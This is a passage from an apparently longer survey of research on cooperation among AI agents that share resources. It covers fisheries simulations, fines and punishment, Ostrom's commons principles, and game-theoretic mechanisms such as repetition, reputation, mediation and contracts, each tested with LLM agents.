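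Agents can also learn from one another's results. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, studied fisheries where nobody told the agents how their actions affected their payoffs. The agents could see how well others had done and imitate them, and each round they could propose a rule in ordinary language and vote on the proposals. When the researchers removed both imitation and voting, groups lasted an average of 16 rounds out of a possible 50. They lasted 18 with imitation alone and 27 with voting alone. Groups that started out selfish did best with voting alone, lasting 38 rounds.

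Imitation may have done so little because overfishing pays off in the short term. In the month when one agent takes 20 tons and the others take 10, the overfisher is the most successful agent on the lake, so agents that copy success will overfish too. Voting at least directs attention to what everyone should do, but it can still produce a bad rule. Where fish regrew quickly, groups running GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 stuck to cautious limits and lasted about 30 rounds, while groups running DeepSeek-R1 raised their limits gradually and often reached round 50. Some altruistic groups of smaller models caught so little that members starved.

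These votes were not binding. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents in a version of GovSim wrote laws as short computer programs, which took effect automatically if a majority approved. Each agent needed 7 tons of fish a round, or 35 for the group, and an agent that ran out of savings starved. With a lake of 100 tons, which can supply 50 a round, nobody starved and the fishery survived in 21 of 40 runs without laws and 30 of 40 with them. The improvement was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of tests.

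When the lake's capacity shrank to 56 tons, laws hardly helped. A lake that size yields 28 tons a round, exactly enough for four agents. Groups avoided starvation in 1 of 40 runs with laws and in none without. The agents often proposed expelling members, but when the ballot named who would be expelled, they passed only 1.6% of those laws. In a controlled comparison using a single law, agents approved an expulsion 8% of the time when the ballot named the agent to be expelled, and 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a later round and the ballot showed no effects. Most voters in the second case mentioned the expulsion in their explanations, so they had not overlooked it.

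A reserve worked better than expulsion. When Rehm gave the group a reserve of 100 tons, the group avoided starvation in 11 of 40 runs, and in ten of those all five agents stayed. The reserve was large enough to cover a shortage of 7 tons a round, which adds up to at most 84 tons over 12 rounds. But the agents had to pass a law to share it out, and in most runs they failed to do so in time or overfished anyway. For agents that share an energy supply or a budget, setting aside a reserve while supplies are plentiful may be easier than agreeing on cuts once supplies run short.

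### How large a fine has to be

A norm without penalties depends on goodwill, which rival firms have little reason to build into their agents. A fine can replace it. If overuse brings a gain G, and the agent expects to pay a fine F with probability q, then overuse doesn't pay as long as

q × F > G.

In the fishery, the agent that took 20 tons came out 6 tons ahead. If the others always notice and fine it, any fine above 6 tons is enough. If they catch it half the time, the fine has to exceed 12 tons.

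Rule-based agents in Gupta and colleagues' simulations checked one another at random. Each picked another agent, inspected it with some probability, and punished a violation with some probability. Suppose each of the four other agents in the fishery picks one agent at random, inspects it half the time, and punishes half the violations it finds. The overfisher then has only a 23% chance of being fined, so the fine would have to exceed 26 tons, more than two and a half months of sustainable catch, to deter overfishing. An agent that will leave before the next month doesn't share in the cutbacks, so it gains the full 10 tons and the fine has to exceed 44 tons.

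An agent may not own enough to pay a fine that would deter it. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) models fines that cannot exceed the balance of the member who pays them. If an overfisher has only its 20 tons and a 23% chance of being caught, even a fine that takes everything would make it lose only 4.6 tons on average. That is less than the 6 tons it gains by overfishing, so no fine will deter it. The group would have to inspect more often or require a deposit in advance. In GovSim itself, every catch becomes public at the end of the month, so detection is certain and modest fines are enough.

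The condition also assumes that agents weigh the stakes. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested this assumption in a game with a threshold instead of a regrowing stock. Six agents start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, or 20 per agent, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability p. When p is 0.9, contributing an equal share is worthwhile, since each agent keeps 20 units instead of the expected 4 if nobody contributes. When p is 0.1, the group would do better to contribute nothing and keep an expected 36 units each.

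Four of the five models paid about 20 units at every level of risk above zero, and four also paid when the risk was zero. When told that only their own payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid almost nothing at zero risk but still about 20 units at a risk of 10%. They responded to the presence of risk but not its size, a pattern that strong risk aversion could also produce. Either way, if agents treat fines like this, a small chance of a fine might deter them as well as a large one, and the inequality would predict their behaviour poorly.

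A group of agents with fixed habits can also fail when a single member behaves differently. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, usually with no surplus. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one of them with Qwen3-235B, which tended to stop contributing in the last round, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. In the fishery, a combined limit somewhat below 50 tons would protect against one agent's lapse.

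### Who pays to punish

Punishing takes effort but benefits everyone, which creates what game theorists call the second-order free-rider problem. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) describes it with players who contribute nothing, players who contribute, and players who contribute and also spend some of their earnings to fine non-contributors. Whenever someone fails to contribute, players who contribute without punishing earn more than the punishers. If successful types spread, the punishers gradually disappear, leaving no one to stop the free riders.

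Suppose that in the fishery a punisher must spend one ton's worth of effort for every three tons it fines an overfisher. A fine of just over 6 tons then takes a little over 2 tons of effort. If it prevents one repeat of the overfishing, it saves each of the four victims 4 tons, so any one of them would gain by imposing it alone. But each would prefer another to do it, and if all of them wait, nobody does. The 26-ton fine that random checks require takes almost 9 tons of effort, so it has to prevent three repeats before a lone punisher breaks even.

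In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents would take on such costs. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group where they couldn't. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. In the group with sanctions, a member could spend one token to either give another member one token or take three away.

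If all seven agents join that group and contribute all 20 of their tokens, each gets 32 back. An agent that contributes nothing while the others give 20 ends up with 47.4, a gain of 15.4. If the other six are alert, they can cancel that gain by spending only one token each, which together takes 18 tokens from the agent that gave nothing.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 or less |
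|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

The last four rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Most of them free-rode more than the conventional models and avoided the group that could punish them. O3-mini at medium effort was an exception. It always joined that group and always contributed more than 5 tokens. At high effort, the same model averaged 37 tokens a round, fewer than the 40 each agent would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Each token spent on punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target, so heavy punishment can destroy more tokens than cooperation produces.

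Every model rewarded more often than it punished, while people in the original experiment with this design did the opposite (Gürerk and colleagues, 2006). Rewards destroy nothing, but they are a weaker defence against free-riding. A full contributor would need 15.4 tokens in rewards every round to make contributing as attractive as free-riding, whereas a credible threat of punishment costs nothing as long as everyone complies.

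Other experiments also suggest that language models are poor at punishing one another. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but slightly lowered those of the simulated agents, which tended to punish the members who gave most. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed and proposed rules for their own group in 30 runs. They proposed penalties that the simulation or an overseer would apply, but never suggested that members pay to punish each other.

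Central punishment may work better for software, because the operator of a shared server can deduct a fine or slow down an agent with almost no effort, and no agent has to volunteer to punish others. *When Transparency Backfires* models a similar arrangement, in which one leader sees all contributions and can fine everyone else. The leader pays no fines in that model, so the group no longer needs volunteers to punish but does need someone to watch the leader.

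### Ostrom's principles and agents that can be copied

Many human communities solved these problems without an outside ruler. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied shared fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems, and in *Governing the Commons* (1990) drew out eight principles that the lasting ones tended to follow:

1. **Boundaries**: it is clear who may use the resource and what the resource includes.
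2. **Local fit**: the rules suit local conditions.
3. **Collective choice**: the people who live under the rules help to make them.
4. **Monitoring**: someone watches the users and the state of the resource, and answers to the users.
5. **Graduated sanctions**: penalties start small and grow with the seriousness of the violation.
6. **Conflict resolution**: users have a cheap and quick way to settle disputes.
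7. **Right to organise**: outside authorities accept the users' right to make their own rules.
8. **Nested layers**: in large systems, small groups govern themselves within larger ones.

Unlike fishers, AI agents can copy themselves overnight and restart with no memory of past fines, and their owners can replace them at any time. Principles drawn from fishing communities therefore need to be checked one by one for AI agents.

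Rules become easier to fit to local conditions because a program can read the stock every month and set the total catch at whatever exceeds 50 tons. This allows a catch of 50 tons from a full lake of 100 tons and 30 tons from a lake of 80. Monitoring is also easier where every request passes through one server that keeps a log, although the log doesn't cover water or electricity that agents' owners draw elsewhere. Nested layers of governance match the way agents already work, under companies that are themselves under states.

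Boundaries have to be drawn around owners because a firm can copy its agent, which is also why equal quotas failed on the server. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the boundary principle to shared data, model weights and compute, and requires a definition of both the pooled resource and the membership. In collective choice, votes must also go to owners, because a firm with six copies of its agent would otherwise have six votes, and because the firms and their customers bear the consequences.

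Graduated sanctions carry over least well from human communities to AI agents. A small first penalty works on a fisher who remembers it and expects to be on the lake next year. An agent that starts each task with an empty memory learns nothing from a warning, and neither does an agent that replaces the one warned. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, keeps graduated sanctions (warnings, slower access, suspension and bans), but partly to contain harm. Slower access reduces the harm an agent can do per hour, even if it doesn't learn from the penalty. The proposal also limits the influence of newcomers, so a banned agent gains less from a new identity. Penalties still deter if they reach the agent's owner, who remembers the fine and can change the agent.

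Replacing agents can also undermine cooperation, because firms are likely to keep the ones that earn most. Huynh and colleagues simulated this kind of selection using the payoffs from their games. In a population of only six agents, selection favoured the model that contributed least, and at a 90% risk of catastrophe the groups reached their target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. In a population of 30 that mixed freely, selection at moderate and high risk favoured a model that contributed its fair share. A small group of rivals that each copy the highest earner may therefore lose its cooperative members even if every sanction stays in place.

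Conflict resolution matters more when a program applies the penalties, because a faulty rule can punish many agents before anyone notices. Agents seem to respond to fair procedure. Support for expelling another agent fell by 28 percentage points when Rehm told voters that an expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which the law they were considering provided. It fell by only 10 points when Rehm told them that the expelled agent would not survive.

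The comparison with villages does not hold for the right to organise. A village can defend its customs against a distant government, whereas agents have no such standing against owners who can rewrite their instructions. Agents can draft and test rules quickly, but the rules last only if the owners also adopt them.

### What depends on the rules and what on the model

Every simulation of agents "without arrangements" still contains some rules. GovSim's agents see one another's catches and can talk, while the energy agents can do neither. Such details can change the results greatly. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) had the same four buyers and four sellers trade under five sets of market rules, with the same values, costs and instructions. The traders achieved 88.6% of the possible gains when a central procedure collected all the bids and matched them, compared with 56.4% when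 they bargained in random pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100% under the central procedure and 35% in an auction where traders arrived one after another.

Chupilkin studied markets, but the lesson also applies to fisheries. A single simulation tests a model under a particular set of rules, so a collapse in one simulation does not show that the model will ruin every resource it shares. Premise 1 has stronger support because overuse appeared under several sets of rules and in both older and newer models. Overuse still isn't universal, since about half of the groups in Rehm's plentiful fishery managed without any laws.

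The evidence is mixed on premise 2, that greater capability does not reliably solve the problem. In GovSim, the stronger models did better. In Rehm's shrinking fishery, letting agents reason at length before proposing laws and voting increased the runs without starvation from 1 to 11 out of 40, although all 11 groups avoided starvation by reducing their membership. In the energy study, more reasoning effort cut Gemini's average shortfall from 46% to 10% below the level at which the resource regrows best, but made no clear difference to GPT or Grok. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, most of the reasoning models cooperated less than the conventional ones.

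A possible explanation is that reasoning helps an agent pursue whatever goal it has. When overfishing would destroy a fishery within months, even a selfish agent that works out the consequences has a reason to catch less. In a contribution game, an agent earns more by giving nothing, whatever the others give, so a selfish agent that reasons well will free-ride unless it expects punishment. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not tell their agents what to aim for, so the models may have behaved differently partly because they assumed different goals. Competing firms would give their agents a goal, and results from Huynh and colleagues suggest that a single sentence about the agent's own payoff can remove much of the generosity models show by default.

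The modest version of the premise therefore holds. These experiments mostly used small, cheap or older models, so they are weaker evidence about the strongest current ones. But an agent that reasons better could still gain 6 tons by overfishing while the others hold back. It would be more likely to notice that gain, and also to notice a fine large enough to cancel it.

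## Repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts

A fine requires an authority that can set and collect it, and rival firms may not share one. Game theorists have worked out several other ways to make cooperation serve each agent's own interest. Agents can keep dealing with the same partners (repetition), find out how a new partner treated others (reputation), let a third party act for them (mediation), or attach payments to what each of them does (contracts). *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) was the first study to compare all four using the same AI agents and games.

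The examples below use the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. Two agents get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

### Repetition

Suppose A and B play repeatedly, and after each round there is a probability δ that they will play another. Both follow a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. An agent that keeps cooperating can expect

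2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

An agent that defects now gets 3 points, followed by 1 in every later round:

3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when δ is 1/2 or more. If δ is 0.8, for example, the game lasts five rounds on average, and an agent can expect 10 points from cooperating and 7 from defecting.

For repetition to sustain cooperation, the agents must not know which round is the last. If they know that the game ends after round ten, nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both defect. Nothing they do in round nine can then change round ten, so they defect in round nine as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

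Language models follow this logic to very different degrees. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in games of known length, usually ten rounds. In the cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and more than half of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds, compared with 10% to 20% for people in similar experiments. GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated in any round. The strongest models faced each opponent only once per game, so their individual figures are rough.

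Permanent retaliation is also fragile. If each of two agents defects by mistake in one round out of 100, grim trigger ends their cooperation after about 50 rounds on average. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, is more forgiving. But after a single mistake, two tit-for-tat players can take turns retaliating for many rounds.

Affonso describes the Gemini 3 models as close to grim trigger because they cooperated less than 3% of the time right after a partner defected. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 4.5% of the time, and Affonso describes it as close to tit-for-tat. This measure can't really separate the two strategies, since a tit-for-tat player never cooperates right after a defection either. The strategies differ in whether an agent resumes cooperating once its partner does.

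Many models cooperate less when they can see more past rounds of a game, even though they could ignore the older ones. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had copies of seven open-weight models play four games for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round each time, and varied how many past rounds the agents could see. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it saw two past rounds and 21% when it saw 80. In the other ten combinations, agents cooperated at least 95% of the time at every history length.

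Liu and colleagues also replaced the real history with an invented record of cooperation of the same length. Cooperation largely recovered, so it had broken down mainly because of what the agents read, not how much. In the real history, they could still read about a defection from 60 rounds earlier and all the retaliations that followed. Platforms that use repeated interaction to encourage cooperation may therefore do better to show agents only the last few rounds.

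### Reputation

If agents change partners every round, B cannot punish A later, but A's next partner can if it knows what A did. Suppose every later partner sees A's record and refuses to cooperate with a defector. A defector then gets 3 points once and 1 in each later round, as under grim trigger. The threshold is again 1/2, but δ is now the chance that A will play another round with anyone.

Deciding what the record should contain is harder. First-order information covers only what an agent did. As *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) explains, second-order norms also use the partner's reputation, and third-order norms add the agent's own earlier reputation.

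The difference matters when A meets B, a known defector. A can punish B by defecting, which also earns A 1 point instead of 0. But if the record shows only that A defected, A's later partners will mistake A for a cheat. With δ at 0.8 and a permanent record, A gains 1 point now and loses 4 later. A therefore does better to cooperate with B, so B goes unpunished and the threat of punishment doesn't deter defectors.

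An equilibrium is *subgame perfect* if the strategies are still in equilibrium at every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches when everyone follows them. This rules out threats that a player would have no incentive to carry out. First-order reputation can support cooperation in a Nash equilibrium, but that equilibrium may depend on such threats and so may not be subgame perfect.

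Second-order norms solve the problem by treating some defections as justified. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) compares several norms. Under image scoring, a first-order norm, every defection gives an agent a bad reputation. Under simple standing, only defecting against an agent in good standing does. Stern judging also gives a bad reputation to agents that cooperate with those in bad standing. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes a group of norms known as the "leading eight", which are just complex enough to keep cooperation robust in the classical models.

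These classical models often assume that a central party monitors everyone. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies a decentralised alternative in which self-interested AI agents spread reputations by gossip. Both approaches need identity binding, because otherwise firms could give disgraced agents new identities.

### Mediation

A mediator is a third party with a publicly known plan, to which agents may hand their decision. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan is to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for an agent that delegates alone. Delegating becomes a third option:

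| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B cooperates or defects on its own, A gets the same payoff by delegating as by defecting. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and only 1 by defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than A's other options, and is sometimes better. This depends on the mediator defecting on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. If the mediator cooperated instead, a defector could exploit that agent as easily as one that cooperated on its own.

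With more than two agents, a mediator has to deal with free riders. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) gives an example in which three agents can each contribute 1 point to a pool, and the total is doubled and divided equally among all three. If all three contribute, each profits by 1. Suppose a mediator contributes for its delegators whenever there are at least two. If two agents delegate and the third stays out, the outsider profits by 4/3 and the delegators by only 1/3 each. The outsider has no reason to join, because joining would reduce its profit to 1.

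Ivanov and colleagues solve this by having the mediator contribute only 75% of the time when exactly two agents delegate. The outsider's expected profit falls to 1, so it no longer gains by staying out. A stricter mediator could contribute only when all three delegate. An outsider would then earn nothing, but one faulty agent would also reduce everyone else's profit to zero. Under the 75% rule, the two delegators still earn 1/4 each.

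They also trained simple learning agents together with a mediator. With ten agents, a mediator that only maximised the total payoff of the agents that delegated to it achieved almost none of the possible gain. A mediator that also considered the agents' incentives to join achieved 83% of it.

### Contracts

A contract attaches payments between the parties to what each of them does. Suppose A and B agree that a defector pays the other 1.5 points. If both defect, the payments cancel out, so the game becomes:

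| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

A now gets half a point more by cooperating, whatever B does. As with the fine in the first section, any payment above 1 is enough. Both agents have reason to sign, since they get 2 each with the contract and 1 each without it. If both cooperate, neither has to pay.

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) uses the same contract as an example and proves a more general result. In its model, one agent proposes a contract and any other agent can veto it. If the agents can observe everything relevant and contracts can attach large enough payments to any action, every subgame perfect equilibrium maximizes the agents' total reward.

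The drawback is that the proposer takes the whole gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, A could add a signing fee of 1 point. B would then get 2 − 1 = 1, no more than it gets without a contract, and A would get 3. An agent that always proposes could collect all the benefits of cooperation, even though the others sign voluntarily.

Payments can even make things worse if an agent can commit to them without anyone else's consent. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates this with a version of chicken, in which A and B drive towards each other. If A swerves and B goes straight, A gets 1 and B gets 2, which is the highest total. If A goes straight and B swerves, A gets 2 and B gets 0. If both swerve, they get nothing, and if both go straight, they lose 10 each.

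Suppose A binds itself to pay B 20 points if A swerves while B goes straight. A would then lose 19 points in that outcome, more than in a crash. The promise works as a threat, because B can see that A will go straight and so B swerves. A gets 2 instead of 1, the total falls from 3 to 2, and A never has to make the payment.

One remedy is to let any party cancel all the promises before play begins, but Geffner and colleagues consider this unrealistic because the promises are supposed to be binding. They propose instead that agents commit to payments in small steps and continue only while everyone agrees. A party that sees a threat forming can then stop the process before the threat is large enough to matter. They prove that, for nearly all games, this procedure can reach any outcome that has the highest total payoff and that everyone prefers to the original equilibrium. They note that agents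 may still fail to reach such an outcome.

### One theorem for four mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four mechanisms. It applies to any one-shot game with a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player strictly prefers, such as mutual defection and mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Mediation and contracts can then give the players the payoffs of the preferred outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Repetition and reputation with higher-order information can do the same if the chance of another round is high enough. For first-order reputation, or if agents can see only a limited number of past rounds, the proof guarantees only a Nash equilibrium.

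Each proof has the same plan, in which everyone plays a and, if anyone deviates, everyone falls back on s\*. Under repetition, a defector gains once and loses in every later round. The threat is credible because s\* is itself an equilibrium, so no agent gains by abandoning the punishment on its own. Under reputation, agents fall back on s\* whenever they meet someone who has betrayed a partner in good standing. A mediator plays a if everyone delegates to it, and otherwise plays s\* for those who delegated. A contract makes every agent pay a large sum to each agent that plays its part in a. These payments cancel out if everyone complies, but an agent that deviates still pays the others and receives nothing.

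On the 20-teraflop server, a mediator could request 4 teraflops for each of the five agents if all of them delegate, and 8 for each delegator if any agent stays out. A firm that withdrew its agent and requested 8 teraflops would raise total requests to 40, and its agent would get 2 teraflops instead of 4.

Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms as Tewolde and colleagues set them up. If A expects B to defect in every round, ignore the mediator or refuse to sign, A gains nothing by acting differently. Christoffersen and colleagues get a stronger result for contracts, but only with a particular procedure for proposing them.

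This theorem strongly supports premise 3, that some arrangement makes cooperation rational for each party. It covers every one-shot game that has an equilibrium and another outcome that every player strictly prefers to that equilibrium. But it assumes that agents know one another's payoffs, that their records are accurate, and that nobody can escape a payment or overrule the mediator. Contracts also require something that all agents value and can transfer.

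### Six models in four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues then tested whether AI agents would find these cooperative equilibria. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash, which they ran with and without reasoning and counted as two models. They told each agent to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral names such as A0 and A1. They tried every combination of models three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

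The agents played the prisoner's dilemma and three other games:

- **Public goods game**: three agents each decide whether to contribute 1 point to a pool, which multiplies the contributions by 1.5 and divides them equally. Each agent ends up with 1.5 points if all contribute and 1 if none does.
- **Traveller's dilemma**: two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns that same lower price minus 2. Each seller gains by slightly undercutting the other, until both charge 2.
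- **Trust game**: an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if the investor invests and the partner shares, and 4 if neither does. If the investor invests and the partner keeps everything, they get 0 and 20.

Under repetition and reputation, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and agents saw the last three rounds. Even if punishment lasted only three rounds, a defector in the prisoner's dilemma would gain 1 point and lose about 1.95 on average (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512). Under mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a design and then voted for every proposal it approved of. The agents played with the winning design, but a contract took effect only if everyone signed it.

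The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The scores for the separate games are rescaled from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
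| Reputation, first-order | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, higher-order | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. When a mechanism was in place, the agents' most common reasons for their choices were their own payoffs and what the others would rationally do. So the mechanisms seem to have worked as intended, by making it in the agents' own interest to cooperate.

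Contracts have the highest average, but much of their lead comes from the public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma, repetition, mediation and contracts all scored between 0.77 and 0.84, and in the trust game repetition came first. Repetition is weaker with three players because withholding a contribution to punish a free rider also hurts the other contributor, as with the cleaning agents earlier, while a contract can charge the free rider alone.

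A trust score of 0.89 shows that investors usually invested, but not that they got anything back. The two players get 20 points between them whenever the investor invests, whether or not the partner shares.

An average across models can also hide one model's losses under contracts. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody contributed. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each agent gets when everyone contributes and no money changes hands. Claude's figure has a very wide margin of error, but it fits Tewolde and colleagues' remark that Claude was sometimes too nice under contracts.

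### Designing a mediator or a contract

The agents were fairly good at designing mechanisms. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the mediators they proposed made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and so cooperate. The figure was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games. In the public goods game, 94% of the contracts they proposed made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the others did, as did 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. The trust game was harder, with Claude succeeding 83% of the time and the other models 50% to 67%.

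Voting made up for many of the bad designs, since a group needs only one good proposal as long as it chooses that one. In most settings, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time. Mediation scored lower than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when the winning mediator was good. They apparently had less trouble signing a good contract and then cooperating.

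### Why reputation did badly

Reputation had much the same theoretical support as the other mechanisms but by far the lowest scores, partly because many agents defected before anyone had a record. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, the models other than Gemini defected in 50% to 100% of first rounds. Agents then defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round.

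Together these habits can spread defection through a whole population. Suppose A punishes a defector, C sees A's defection and punishes A, and D then punishes C. Only the original defector did anything wrong, but soon everyone has a bad record. In the experiment, higher-order information lowered the scores in all four games, even though it should prevent this spread by showing that A's defection was justified.

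In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the mechanisms differ in how easily agents can see what to do. A contract states the new payoffs explicitly, while under a reputation system the agent has to interpret a complicated record of past encounters. Agents mentioned uncertainty about others' intentions in 58% of their decisions under reputation. They also had no way to agree on a norm for judging the records, such as simple standing, so each used its own. An operator could apply an agreed norm and publish a single label for each agent, but this experiment did not test that.

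Another result suggests confusion. In the prisoner's dilemma with first-order records, the score fell from 0.54 to 0.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%, even though a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. Repetition did about equally well at every setting tested, but the longest history in these tests was four rounds, far short of the 80 that caused trouble for Liu and colleagues' agents.

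### Replicator dynamics

Replicator dynamics is a simple model of what happens when firms keep the agents that earn most. A type's share of the population grows if that type earns more than average and shrinks if it earns less. In the version Tewolde and colleagues used, each step multiplies a model's share by e^(0.1 × payoff) and then rescales the shares so they add up to 1.

Suppose half of a population always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma and half always defects. Cooperators earn 1 point on average and defectors earn 2. The multipliers are about 1.105 for cooperators and 1.221 for defectors, so after one step defectors make up 52.5% of the population. Defectors earn 1 point more than cooperators whatever the mix, so after 50 steps they make up more than 99%. Selection has then lowered the average payoff from 1.5 to about 1, and both types earn less than they did at the start.

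Repetition can reverse this. Suppose half of the agents play grim trigger, half always defect, and δ is 0.8. Averaged over rounds, with later rounds weighted by the chance of reaching them, the payoffs are:

| | Against grim trigger | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 2 | 0.8 |
| **Always defect** | 1.4 | 1 |

In an evenly mixed population, grim-trigger players earn 1.4 and defectors earn 1.2. The grim-trigger players therefore spread, meet one another more often, and earn more, until the average approaches 2.

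Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and ran 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o disappeared because it was the only model that often cooperated, and the score fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With a mechanism, selection removed models that used it badly, and the rest cooperated almost perfectly. Scores rose to 0.99 for repetition and to about 1 for mediation and contracts. The researchers did not calculate this score for reputation, because an agent there meets a changing mix of partners and its payoff does not come from any one match-up. In one public goods run with contracts, Qwen began as the second-highest earner but finished second-lowest.

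These results depend on where selection starts. In the example above, grim trigger earns more than constant defection only if it makes up more than a quarter of the population. Below that, grim-trigger players meet each other too rarely, and defectors take over. The six models already averaged 0.59 or more under these three mechanisms when selection began. A market that starts with mostly uncooperative agents could end in universal defection, which is still an equilibrium.

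The simulation also selected from only six existing models. A firm could build an agent to exploit the others, and that agent might do well as long as enough cooperators remained. Tewolde and colleagues leave agents tuned for such purposes to future work.

### From the laboratory to rival firms

Tewolde warns against reading the scores as a final ranking of the mechanisms, because the study tried only one or two versions of each. Contracts could score lower if they were chosen differently, and a reputation system with a shared norm might do much better.

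All four base games are also one-shot games whose outcomes have no lasting effects. In a fishery, the fallback s\* may mean that everyone overfishes, so punishing one offender could empty the lake for everyone. The threat of retaliation might deter overfishing very well, but a single mistake or misunderstanding could trigger it and do permanent damage. Contracts suit such resources better, because a payment punishes the offender without depleting the fish further.

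Enforcement is probably the biggest difference between the experiment and real markets. The researchers' software observed every action, moved every payment and carried out the mediator's plan exactly. Rival firms would need someone to do all of this. Contracts require a party that can verify what agents did and collect from them, and mediation requires one that can act for them. Repetition only requires agents to recognise their partners and remember what they did. The mechanisms that did best in the experiment therefore also depend most on an outside authority, which premise 6 discusses.

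Newer models have since replaced those in the study, and Affonso's results show how much cooperation can change between versions. Across the cooperation games, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while that of Google's Flash models rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 57% for Gemini 3. Even if a mechanism works well with today's agents, its operator would have to test it again whenever a firm updates its model.

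Premise 4 holds that real agents find a cooperative arrangement and keep to it. CoopEval gives good evidence that they can find one, at least in small games with clear rules, because self-interested agents wrote workable mediators and contracts and usually chose them. It gives much less evidence that they keep to one, because agents could not break a signed contract or overrule a mediator after delegating to it. They were free to stop cooperating only under repetition and reputation, where scores were lower. Outside CoopEval, Gemini 3 Pro's defections in the final round and the effects of long histories also suggest that agents may abandon an arrangement when its threats no longer apply or old grievances accumulate.

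### Mechanism cards

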